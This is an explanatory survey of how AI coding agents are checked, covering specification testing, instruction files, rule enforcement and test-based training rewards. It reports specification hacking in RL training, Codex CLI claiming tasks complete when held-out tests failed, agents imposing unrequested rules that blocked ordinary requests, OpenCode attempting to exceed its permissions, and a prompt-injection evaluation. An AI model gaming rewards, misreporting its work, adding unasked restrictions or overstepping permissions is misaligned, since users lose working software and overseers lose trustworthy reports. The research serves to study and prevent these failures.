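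In 3DGen, three cooperating GPT-4 agents read the official standard and draft a description of the format. A solver then generates test messages, including ones on which two drafts disagree. Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, labels each message valid or invalid, and the agents revise the description until it matches the labels. The system produced verified code for 20 internet formats. Human experts had already described seven of these, and 3DGen showed that three of their descriptions were wrong. It also found 11 cases in which Wireshark doesn't enforce a constraint from the standard. But in two cases the new description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a necessary constraint. The proof didn't catch these omissions because the generated C code matched the descriptions.

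### Testing a specification before there is any code

Since a specification can be wrong, it needs tests of its own, and these don't have to wait for a program. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, starts from a set of inputs with known correct outputs. The specification must accept every one of these pairs, or it is too strong. The tester then changes each correct output into several wrong ones, called mutants, and counts how many the specification rejects:

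score = mutants rejected ÷ all mutants

A specification that accepts everything scores 0, and one that rejects every mutant scores 1.

Lahiri's example is the shared-elements specification that an empty result satisfies. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right answer is 4 and 5. The specification rejects the mutant 6, which is not in both lists, but it accepts 4 alone and 5 alone, and its score is 0.6. The fault is a single logical connective. The specification requires a number to be in both lists if it is in the result, but the "if" should be "if and only if".

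Lahiri tried the method on 64 hand-labelled Dafny specifications. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Some exceptions came from labelling mistakes and others from mistakes in the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a correct specification appeared to be too strong.

The retry contract can go through the same procedure, with illustrative numbers. Each outcome has two parts: how many charges remain on the customer's card (0, 1 or 2), and whether the shop confirms or cancels the order. That makes six possible outcomes. The owner describes four situations:

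- The payment goes through and the reply arrives.
- The payment goes through and the reply gets lost.
- The connection fails before any money moves, and a retry would work.
- The bank refuses the card.

In the refused-card case, the right outcome is no charge and a cancelled order. In the other three, it is one charge and a confirmed order. Each of the four situations also has five wrong outcomes, which gives 20 mutants.

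| Contract | Accepts all four right outcomes? | Mutants rejected | A wrong outcome it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one charge | No, it rejects the refused card | Not scored | |
| At most one charge | Yes | 8 of 20 | The shop confirms an order nobody paid for |
| One charge if the shop confirms the order, none if it cancels | Yes | 16 of 20 | The shop cancels an order the customer could have paid for |
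| As above, and the shop cancels exactly when the bank refuses the card | Yes | 20 of 20 | None |

The requirement "exactly one charge" is too strong, although it is the obvious way to write down what the owner asked for. A module that cancels every order and leaves no charge would satisfy the contract that scored 16 out of 20, even though that contract looks careful.

A perfect score covers only the situations and outcomes on the list. Suppose the payment service is down all afternoon and the owner wants the shop to hold orders until it recovers. "On hold" is not a listed outcome, so the contract that scored 20 out of 20 would reject a module that correctly holds the orders. Or suppose the list had recorded confirmations received instead of charges. After a lost reply, a module that charges twice receives only one confirmation. The double charge would look the same as the right outcome,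 and no mutant could expose it.

The choice of mutants also matters. Lahiri's tool makes simple changes, such as adding a random number to an integer or dropping an element from a list. Endres and colleagues instead asked a model for many programs that attempt the task and kept the wrong ones, because these contain the kinds of mistakes programmers make. When verified code exists, a tester can also mutate the code and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to rule out the change. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) applied this method to 794 real Dafny programs. Amaral and Mendes examined part of the results by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

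### How well models write specifications

In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released Verus-SpecBench, which tests model-written specifications on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They test preconditions and postconditions separately, which gives four kinds of test case. The sorted-list search described earlier, with positions counted from zero, gives an example of each:

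| The specification must | Test case | Faulty specification that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept valid inputs | Find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | One that requires each number to exceed the last |
| Reject invalid inputs | Find 2 in 3, 2, 3, which is unsorted | One that checks only the list's length |
| Accept right outputs | −1 when looking for 24 in the sorted list | One that allows only positions holding the number |
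| Reject wrong outputs | 3 when looking for 20, which first occurs at 1 | One that allows any position holding the number |

The site's official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Bad examples are harder to find, so the team used "hacks", which are inputs that competitors design to break each other's solutions. If the site rules a hack invalid, it becomes an input the specification must reject. If the hack is valid and makes a solution fail, the solution's wrong answer becomes an output the specification must reject. These wrong answers come from people who were trying to solve the problem, so they are more realistic than ones made by random changes.

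Verus specifications are logical statements that normally cannot run. The evaluator first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each case. If neither proof succeeds, it runs the case on a version of the specification compiled into ordinary Rust code, using a Verus feature the team extended for this purpose. A specification counts as correct only if it passes every case.

Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8%, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, while three open models solved 21.5% to 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the benchmark had tested only whether specifications accept valid inputs and correct outputs, so about a quarter of its specifications that passed those tests were too weak to reject invalid inputs or wrong outputs. This may be partly because the three sample cases agents saw for each problem included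 none that a specification should reject.

Few of these failures happened because the problems were hard to program. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, and it solved 153 of them in Python. The model also missed errors when reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 (26%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. A team that has a model review its specifications should therefore run mutants as well.

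The same gap between form and meaning appears outside program specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying and checking what agents plan to do. When leading models translate ordinary language into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, more than 90% of their formulas are well formed, but many have the wrong meaning. In one benchmark that used a language for describing planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid but only 24.8% were correct. The best specially trained model got 34.2% correct. GPT-4o is an old model, and the survey rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of its nine main claims, so the percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

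When the code already exists, models can also copy its mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement together with a C program that might or might not meet it. For the 903 wrong programs, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Each model wrote a well-formed, faithful specification for only about a quarter of them. Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass verification, 74 because they were too weak and 111 because they described the program's wrong behaviour as if it were required.

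This is a reason to write the contract before the code, as the shop can do with its retry module. But on correct programs, only 9.3% of specifications passed verification when the models were given the requirement and the function's signature, compared with 18.5% when they were given the requirement and the code, partly because the proof hints depend on how the code works. Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, then write the full specification with the code in view. This alone barely raised the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs, from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Adding several rounds of feedback from the verifier and a judge model raised it to 799.

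### When training rewards a weak specification

A weak specification does more damage when the verifier's verdict is also used as a reward in training. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, rewarding it when the verifier accepted its work. During training, the average reward on validation tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan read the model's answers to the five validation problems the system had logged and found that much of the apparent skill came from the specifications.

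In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer from the farm's two side lengths, and the model called it. Tan classes both as specification hacking. The cowbell program would give users wrong answers. The farm program gives the right area, but it harms training because the model earned a reward without learning to solve anything. The reward scheme also gave partial credit for code that compiled but failed verification, and the model drifted towards short templates that compile.

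A model trained on the specification "at most one charge" could earn full reward in the same way, by writing a module that never charges anybody. The verifier would correctly accept that module, because zero charges satisfies the specification.

Tan responded by cleaning the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task for how faithful its specification was, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the problem was. Only 1,149 of 2,334 Dafny tasks survived the filter. Trained on these, the small model peaked at 24.7% on held-out tasks and ended at 9.7%. Tan then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could revise its program up to three times after reading the verifier's error messages, and its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the lower figure is the small model's final result.)

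We don't know how much of the original 58.1% came from exploiting specifications. Five problems are too few to estimate it, and the filter removed easy tasks along with faulty ones, so scores would have fallen even without any exploitation. A model did the filtering and probably missed some weak specifications.

### Whether a proof only moves the problem

Only the user can confirm that a specification captures their intent, so sceptics can object that a proof leaves the hard part undone. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) concede in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* that formalizing intent "only relocates the trust problem".

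The new location can still be better. The final retry contract takes two sentences, whereas the module might take several hundred lines, and the contract stays the same when an agent rewrites the module. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, argues on these grounds that engineers should review specifications and treat code as something they can regenerate. In the paper's experiment, Claude Code built a small coding agent from a 926-word description, and that agent built a working version of itself from the same description. But the description was in plain English, and an engineer can read it in five minutes. A shop owner cannot review a page of Dafny, and the 3DGen results show that experts make mistakes in formal descriptions too.

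Proofs against unreviewed specifications also provide some evidence that a program is correct, and figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much. When GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications, 25.2% of correct programs and 3.7% of wrong ones passed verification. If half of all programs are correct, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to 0.252 ÷ (0.252 + 0.037), or about 87%. That is useful, but far from the certainty people associate with a proof. The estimate also comes from programming-contest problems, with the model's reasoning mode switched off.

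Another way to gain confidence in a specification without the user is to write it twice and compare the versions. For prose specifications, Monperrus recommends having two engineers or two models implement the same description, because any difference between the results reveals an ambiguity. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues sampled 30 specifications for a task whose answer is −1 only when no suitable position exists. The most common version appeared eight times and wrongly allowed −1 in every case. The correct version appeared five times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

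To address this, they build two artificial notations for each task, with different structures so the model cannot reuse the same reasoning in both. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On a set of harder programming problems, this method accepted a specification for 8.8% of tasks. Voting accepted one for 48.8%, even though the model had produced a correct specification for only 13.0%, so voting must have been wrong on most of the tasks it accepted. The stricter method is more trustworthy but gives no answer for most tasks.

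Agreement between a specification and a program also means little if one depends on the other. In Maji (2026), *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, one model turned the entry criteria of a clinical trial into a formal condition, and another wrote a program from the same text without seeing the condition's contents. Even when the same model did both tasks, the program met the condition in only 59.3% of trials. Some of this disagreement came from the prompts, since one asked for a literal reading and the other for an interpretation. When both sides received the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 programs passed at the first attempt, because they had no chance to disagree. In another case, a program passed by calling the condition it was supposed to satisfy.

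Automatic checks can remove many bad specifications, but they cannot choose between two reasonable ones. Dai and colleagues studied a task of checking whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The task description doesn't cover an empty word. In one notation, eight of the model's ten specifications gave "no" for an empty word, and in the other all ten gave "yes". More computation cannot show which result the user wants, but because the specifications disagree on this case, the user can settle it by answering one question instead of reading a page of logic.

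The agent can also turn mutants that a contract wrongly accepts into questions, much like TiCoder's tests. For example, the contract that scored 16 out of 20 accepts a cancelled order after a failed connection. The agent can ask the shop owner, "If the connection fails before any money moves, may the shop cancel the order without trying again?" The owner's "no" supplies the missing half of the contract, and the owner never has to read the contract.

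## Writing rules for the agent and enforcing them

The contract for the retry module covers one piece of work. The shop's team also wants some rules to apply to every task, such as keeping test runs away from the live payment service, without having to type them into each request. The team can put such a rule in an instruction file, as advice, or write a program that stops the agent from breaking it. If they write a program, it has to enforce exactly what the rule requires.

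### What instruction files contain

According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 public repositories have an instruction file. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 12 Python projects whose developers had added an instruction file. Across its 138 tasks, the files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003. Eight of the 12 projects' files gave an overview of the code. Many agents can also draft the file when given a single command.

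*CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) groups the rules in these files into three classes. Process rules govern commands and tools, source rules govern how the code is written, and architectural rules govern dependencies between parts of the program. The file for Microsoft's VS Code editor has all three. It forbids one command for compiling the code, prefers a particular function style, and bars one component from directly changing another's stored settings. A shop's file might require tests to use a mock payment service, amounts to be in whole cents, and all payment calls to come from one folder.

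A rule has no effect if it never reaches the model. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md by default but not AGENTS.md, so McMillan had to add an import line to test the two together (*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, 2026). Agents are even less likely to read rules kept elsewhere in a project. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) summarises a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents opened a project's separate rules on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them.

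### Whose rule wins

Several people write instructions for the same agent, and these sometimes conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's, and last a set of defaults that developers and users can change. Under the Spec, the model should treat text it finds in files, web pages and tool results as information, and follow instructions in that text only if someone with authority has told it to.

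An instruction file is hard to place in this order. The user's team usually wrote it, but it reaches the model as a file, and anyone who can edit the repository can change it. Sharma therefore advises organisations to guard it as carefully as the scripts that build and release their software. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file nearest to the code being edited overrides one further away, and an explicit request in the chat overrides both.

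Models don't follow such rankings reliably. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed training models to prioritize privileged instructions. McMillan cites later work in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to formal rank. A ranking also doesn't help when two rules in the same file conflict, because they have the same author and the same rank.

### What changes when an agent reads the rules

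Gloaguen and colleagues tested four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents worked on the new benchmark and on 300 older tasks from popular Python projects. They worked either without an instruction file, with one written by a model, or, on the new benchmark only, with the developers' own file.

| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in success | Change in cost |
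|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Older tasks | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by a model | New benchmark | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | New benchmark | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

The changes in success could all have been due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. Agents did cost more to run with a file. They ran more tests and did more searching and reading. They also used the tools the file named, running uv, a package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The overviews of the code didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend writing only what an agent needs and cannot already find in the project, such as an unusual convention.

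Using a tool that the file names is an easy test of obedience, since a single use counts. McMillan set a stricter one in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code. The file required the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "@tracked". Without the rule, no model ever wrote this comment. With it, Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the study, wrote the comment in roughly two-thirds of functions. McMillan then varied the file:

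| What varied | Range | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top or bottom of 250 lines | 67.7%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradicting rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was detectable after correcting for the number of comparisons. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction make no difference, but position and number of files could still have an effect of up to about six points. The task mattered much more. The agent wrote the comment in 71.3% of functions when it built a dashboard and in 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar.

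Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function came with about 5.6% lower odds of the comment. At a steady rate, that would take compliance from 70% to about 57% over ten functions, but the decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs testing on new data. The rule was also unusual because the comment had no bearing on the task. The agent may forget such a comment more easily than a rule about money, but it may find a rule that takes thought to apply harder to follow. Still, a team that relies on a file should expect the agent to miss even a simple rule some of the time, and rearranging the file probably won't help much.

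### Two rules that clashed

Dhuri ran a preregistered study in October 2026, depositing the hypotheses and analysis code in an outside archive before the first run. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) each extended small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control, in three steps per application. The agents worked with no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri had written held-out tests for every task in advance. The table gives the average share of these tests that passed at the last step.

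| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI's fall came from a conflict between two rules in the file, which Dhuri had not foreseen. One rule said that code handling a request someone might send again, such as a payment call, must require an idempotency key. The sender attaches this label so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and not act on it twice. The other rule was to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI added the key to parts of the applications where the task hadn't mentioned one, and those parts then refused any request without it. The held-out tests failed because they never sent a key.

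The agent's own tests passed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete when fewer than half of the held-out tests passed. Its reading of the rule was defensible, since the file also told agents to take the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The rule would be a good one for the shop's checkout, because an idempotency key is a standard defence against charging a customer twice, but the file didn't make clear where the rule applied.

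This dramatic result comes from a small study in which each combination of agent, application and file ran once. The applications had about 60 to 125 lines of code and 5 to 12 held-out tests, so a single misreading could make an application fail most of its tests. The whole loss came from six of the 12 applications that Codex CLI worked on, and all 11 mistaken reports came from four of them. The tests also encode Dhuri's own reading of the two rules. Codex CLI ran a different model from the one Dhuri had registered, and Gemini CLI completed only part of its work because the prepaid credit ran out.

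The study could not have shown much benefit from the file either, because it found no real bugs that the rules could have prevented. Its automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all the agents' code, and every one was a false alarm.

Dhuri also set out to test whether a rules file keeps agents within their permissions. The study used four kinds of situation in which an agent could overstep them, three of which involved a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests before they reach the service. Agents were meant to run both with and without the gate, but because of an error in the run script, the runs with no file and with the rules file always had it in those three situations, and only the neutral-file runs went without it. The study therefore cannot show whether the rules file changes how often agents cross a boundary. Behind the gate, agents tried to overstep their permissions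 in 5 of 90 runs, three without the file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. The paper's conclusion that a file is only advice is sensible, but for permissions it rests more on how files and gates work than on a measured comparison.

A contradicting rule made no difference in McMillan's study but lowered one agent's score by a third in Dhuri's. The findings are compatible because the scores of Dhuri's other three agents barely changed, and one of those agents was Claude Code, the only one McMillan tested.

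### Why studies of helpfulness disagree

Dhuri's review of earlier work lists four studies of rules files with different results. Zhang and colleagues found that the files helped agents complete tasks, and Lulla and colleagues found that they reduced running time and output. Khatri found no measurable difference in correctness, and Gloaguen and colleagues found higher cost without a clear gain. McMillan describes the Gloaguen study as showing that the files tend to reduce success, but the study's figures show no significant change in either direction.

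Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what each study counts as help. Tests for a bug fix check whether the bug is gone but rarely check whether the new code follows the team's conventions, so a file of conventions could work as intended without changing the success rate. Results also depend on what the file contains. A model-written summary of the repository tells the agent little that it couldn't read for itself, and the agent has to process the extra text on every task.

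A study's baseline also limits what it can find. Dhuri's agents passed about 98% of the held-out tests without any rules file, so a file could hardly raise their scores but could easily lower them. An average over several agents also may not describe any of them. In matched comparisons, the rules file lowered the agents' scores by 7.7 points overall, but by only 1.3 points with Codex CLI excluded. A team therefore can't learn much from asking whether instruction files help in general. It can run its own agent on a few of its own tasks with and without the file, and check whether the code works and follows the conventions the team cares about.

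### How rules go stale

A rule that was accurate when somebody wrote it can become false, because people often don't update the file when the code changes. Suppose the shop's file contains the line "The payment service has no way to look up an earlier payment", but the service has had one since last spring. An agent that trusts the file would leave out the lookup that prevents double charges. A human colleague might notice the mismatch or ask somebody, but agents tend to trust the file over the code.

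Dhuri never ran a planned test of outdated rules, but describes an experiment on them from Xu and Wu's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

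That is a large effect for one sentence, but preferring the code is not always right. If the team decided last week to store all amounts in whole cents, most of the existing code will still break the new rule, and the team wants the agent to follow the file. The agent can't tell a new decision from an old one unless the file shows which is which. A date and a reason beside each rule would help, as would an instruction to report any mismatch between the file and the code instead of silently resolving it.

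### Turning rules into checks: ContextCov

ContextCov, the system that Sharma built, reads an instruction file and generates programs that enforce it. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts each rule with its scope. The line "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend. ContextCov keeps track of the headings above each line, and a language model uses them to rewrite the line as a full sentence that includes the scope.
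2. It routes the rule by type. A language model decides whether the rule concerns commands, the text of the code, the structure of the program, or a design principle that takes judgement to apply.
3. It generates a check. For the first three types, a coding agent writes a short Python function, tries it on samples and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. For design principles, the agent writes guidance for a judge model. Developers can read and edit everything before it takes effect.
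4. It intercepts the action. To catch a forbidden command, ContextCov places a small program with the same name where the computer will find it first. It checks source rules by parsing the code, and structural rules by mapping which files import which.
5. It returns an error. If the agent tries the compile command that VS Code's file forbids, the command doesn't run, and the agent sees the rule and what to do instead. The judge model only issues warnings, because it may be wrong.

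Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 software issues from 12 Python projects, with OpenCode and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from the projects' contributor guides and configuration files. ContextCov turned the instructions into 788 checks. One baseline agent only read the instruction file, while another also received comments from a critic model that compared its work with the file. Both the critic and ContextCov could send work back up to five times.

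| Method | Final work with no violations | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The middle column favors ContextCov because its own checks decided what counted as a violation, and only the ContextCov agent saw their results while it worked. The checks also made mistakes. People reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks reported in the projects' existing code and found that about one in six was wrong. The critic's 50.3% is especially uncertain because the paper gives the same figures, 151 clean results and 1.01 violations on average, for a separate measure in which the critic judged its own agent's work. One set of figures may be a copy of the other.

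The rise in solved issues is better evidence, because the projects' own tests measured it. The difference from each baseline was only just statistically significant. ContextCov solved 13 more issues than the agent that only read the file, with gains of nine in one project and five in another. Some of this may come from the extra rounds of correction, which the plain agent didn't get. In pylint, the project with the most checks (135), solved issues fell from three out of six to none. Overly strict checks could explain that drop, but six issues are too few to show that they do.

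When a rule is ambiguous, ContextCov takes the strict reading, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a wrongful block, while a violation that nobody notices stays in the code. That is reasonable for package managers but risky for the shop's rule "Retry every network call three times", because the error messages from a literal check would push the agent towards code that charges customers twice. Codex CLI also took a strict reading in Dhuri's study, but other agents could read the same sentence differently, whereas a check in code holds every agent to one reading.

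The checks also help find stale rules. ContextCov reported 5,435 possible violations in code that people had already accepted. Each one means the code is wrong, the check is wrong, or the rule no longer describes the project. When accepted code breaks a rule in many places, somebody should probably look at the rule first.

### What gets lost in translation

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much the result varies when a model translates the same rules several times. Their system, FORGE, checks every action an agent proposes against rules written in Datalog, a logic language, using a record of what happened earlier. They had a model translate an airline's customer service rules ten times, five with each of two versions of the procedure.

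The procedure numbered every requirement in the rulebook and linked each Datalog rule to the requirement behind it. A model that couldn't see the original text described each Datalog rule in plain English, and the system compared the description with that text. Finally, the translated rules had to agree with a judge model on every decision in a set of recorded conversations, and all ten translations passed.

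The researchers then used each translation to control an agent in 15 new conversations, five on each of three tasks. The share of conversations that ended well ranged from 53.3% to 100%. Three of the ten translations scored 100%, the same as rules the researchers had written by hand. With the later version of the procedure, the average was 89.3%.

In those later runs, seven of the eight failures occurred on the same task, where the rules blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. The main fault was in how the translation combined the conditions. In simplified form:

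| Version | The customer may cancel if |
|---|---|
| Rulebook | the seat is in business class, or the booking is less than 24 hours old, or the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer has insurance and a covered reason |
| Faulty translation | the customer has a covered reason, and one of the other conditions also holds |

A reason such as illness matters only for customers who rely on their insurance, but the translation required one for every cancellation. The translated rules checked for a reason by searching the conversation for certain phrases. They missed the wording this customer used, so they blocked the cancellation. The hand-written rules missed it too, but this did no harm because the customer qualified in another way. Some translations also required the customer's most recent message to confirm the cancellation, which blocked it as well.

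The recorded conversations could not reveal this. They contained only three decisions about cancellations, and the judge model had labelled all three as violations, so a rule that forbids every cancellation would have matched the judge's labels. The retry contracts in the previous section had to accept four right outcomes before anybody counted how many wrong ones they rejected, and the airline's rules needed the same test. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so they could agree on the same misreading.

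With only three test tasks, the exact percentages don't mean much. The lowest score among the later five translations, 66.7%, came from failing one task five times. But the experiment still shows that agreement on past decisions is weak evidence when those decisions all went the same way.

Good rules in code can help an agent finish its work. On the full airline benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues found that enforcing their Datalog rules raised the average success of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, since an agent that is told why an action was refused can often correct itself. Enforcement can also prevent an agent from finishing its work. In a test where hidden text in documents is meant to mislead the agent, their rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

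### Deciding how to treat each rule

Whether to enforce a rule with a check depends on how much time the check would save and how much it would waste. Let v be the chance that an agent breaks the rule on a task when it has only read the rule, and L the time lost when that happens. Let f be the chance that the check blocks correct work, and B the time lost to a wrongful block. A check that catches nearly all violations is worth having when v × L > f × B, as long as the total net time saved also exceeds the time spent writing and maintaining the check.

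Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 2% chance per task of running a test against the live payment service, and cleaning up takes 600 minutes. The expected loss is 12 minutes per task. A check that wrongly blocks 1% of tasks, for 10 minutes each, wastes an average of 0.1 minutes per task, so the shop should enforce the rule. A rule about comments might have a 35% chance of violation, but each violation takes half a minute to fix, so the expected loss is about 0.18 minutes per task. If a check wrongly blocks 5% of tasks, for 5 minutes each, it wastes an average of 0.25 minutes per task, so the rule should stay as advice.

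A team can sort its rules as follows:

1. Delete whatever the agent can easily find elsewhere in the project, and correct whatever is out of date.
2. Give each remaining rule a scope and its exceptions. For any two rules that might clash, imagine a task where both apply, and write down which one wins. This also applies to rules that the team has drawn from users' corrections.
3. Compare v × L with f × B. Leave the rule as advice if enforcement isn't worth the trouble.
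4. If it is, ask whether a program can recognise a violation from something it can observe, such as a command, an import or the order of events. If so, enforce the rule in code.
5. If recognising a violation takes an understanding of meaning, send the work to a judge model and treat its verdict as a warning. Where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, have a person decide, or find a cruder rule that a program can enforce.
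6. Test every check on actions it must allow as well as actions it must block, then run it on the existing code. Repeat this whenever the rule or the project changes.

Rules about the order of events can catch problems that ordinary tests miss. In one demonstration, Palumbo and colleagues stopped a coding agent from publishing its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. A scan from before the edit didn't count. The agent wrote a search feature that passed its tests but had a security hole. The rule forced the agent to run a scan, which found the hole, and the agent repaired the code before publishing it. The agent didn't need to recognise the danger itself, but the method does depend on a scanner that can.

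For the shop, the sorting might come out like this:

| Rule | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never test against the live payment service | Code: the agent gets no live credentials, and a gate blocks the address | One mistake can charge real customers |
| Only the payments folder may call the payment service | Code: a check on imports | A program can see every import |
| Don't release a payment change until the lost-reply test has passed since the last edit | Code: a check on the order of events | The harness records edits and test runs |
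| Explain beside each retry why repeating the call is safe | Judge model, as a warning | Somebody has to understand the explanation |
| Prefer short functions | Advice | Violations are cheap and exceptions are common |
| Retry every network call three times | Rewrite before deciding | It is wrong for payments |

The last rule could become "Retry network calls that only read data up to three times; before repeating a payment, look up the first one". A program can count the retries in most of the code. A test that simulates a lost reply can check whether the module looks up the right payment better than a rule about how the agent should work, because the test shows how the software behaves when it runs.

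## Using tests as the reward

The shop can change its rules and tests at any time, but the model behind its agent is already trained, and the training reward for coding work often came from tests. Large-scale training of this kind takes hundreds of thousands of tasks, each with its own tests. Model developers get most of these tasks from changes that programmers have already made to public projects.

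### From a merged change to a training task

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, somebody who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Many pull requests fix a problem that a user described in an issue, and many add tests for the fix. One merged request can therefore supply a problem, a solution and a way to check other solutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, explain how the Qwen team converts them into tasks:

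1. A language model splits the change into a fix patch, which alters the program, and a test patch, which alters the tests.
2. The system restores the project to its state before the fix and adds the test patch.
3. A building agent installs what the project needs and writes a script that runs the tests. If they are awkward to run, it may write a new test instead.
4. Another check rejects the script if it only searches the source files for certain text and never runs the program.
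5. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the agent revises it, up to a set number of turns.
6. In training, the model receives the issue and the old code. Its work earns a reward of 1 if the script passes and 0 if it fails.

Letting the agent revise its scripts raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out sample. On 320 other pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the old code from the fixed code in 85.0% of cases. This fell to 77.8% when Chen and colleagues excluded scripts that merely searched for text. The team started with 33.3 million pull requests and ended up with 807,693 tasks. An earlier training set, described in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), had 2,438.

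If the tests fail before the fix and pass after it, we know that they run, that at least one solution passes, and that doing nothing earns no reward. But this check covers only two versions of the program, and a model in training will write many others.

Suppose the shop's finished retry module becomes a training task, with the user's original request, "Add a retry module to pay again", as the instruction. The merged code has a function, find_earlier_charge, that looks up the first payment before paying again. The test imports that function, simulates a payment service that takes the money but loses the reply, and requires exactly one charge. The old code fails the test and the merged code passes, so the pipeline accepts the task.

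The test is still bad. The old checkout never retried, so it also left exactly one charge after a lost reply. It fails only because it has no function called find_earlier_charge. A module that never retries but defines an empty function with that name would earn the full reward, while a correct module that prevents double charges with an idempotency key, and so doesn't need the function, would earn nothing.

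### How wrong verdicts affect learning

A false positive is a wrong attempt that passes, and a false negative is a right attempt that fails. Let α be the share of wrong attempts that pass and β the share of right attempts that fail. Right attempts earn 1 − β on average and wrong attempts earn α, so the gap in expected reward between right and wrong work is

(1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β

Perfect tests have a gap of 1. If both error rates are 10%, the gap is 0.8. If the two rates add up to 100%, right and wrong work earn the reward equally often, and above that, wrong work earns it more often.

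The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attempts are right, and the tests fail 10% of the right attempts and pass 10% of the wrong ones. The tests then reward 90 of the right attempts and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The table gives the share of rewarded attempts that are right for other cases.

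| Attempts that are right | Both error rates 10% | False positives cut to 5% | False negatives cut to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
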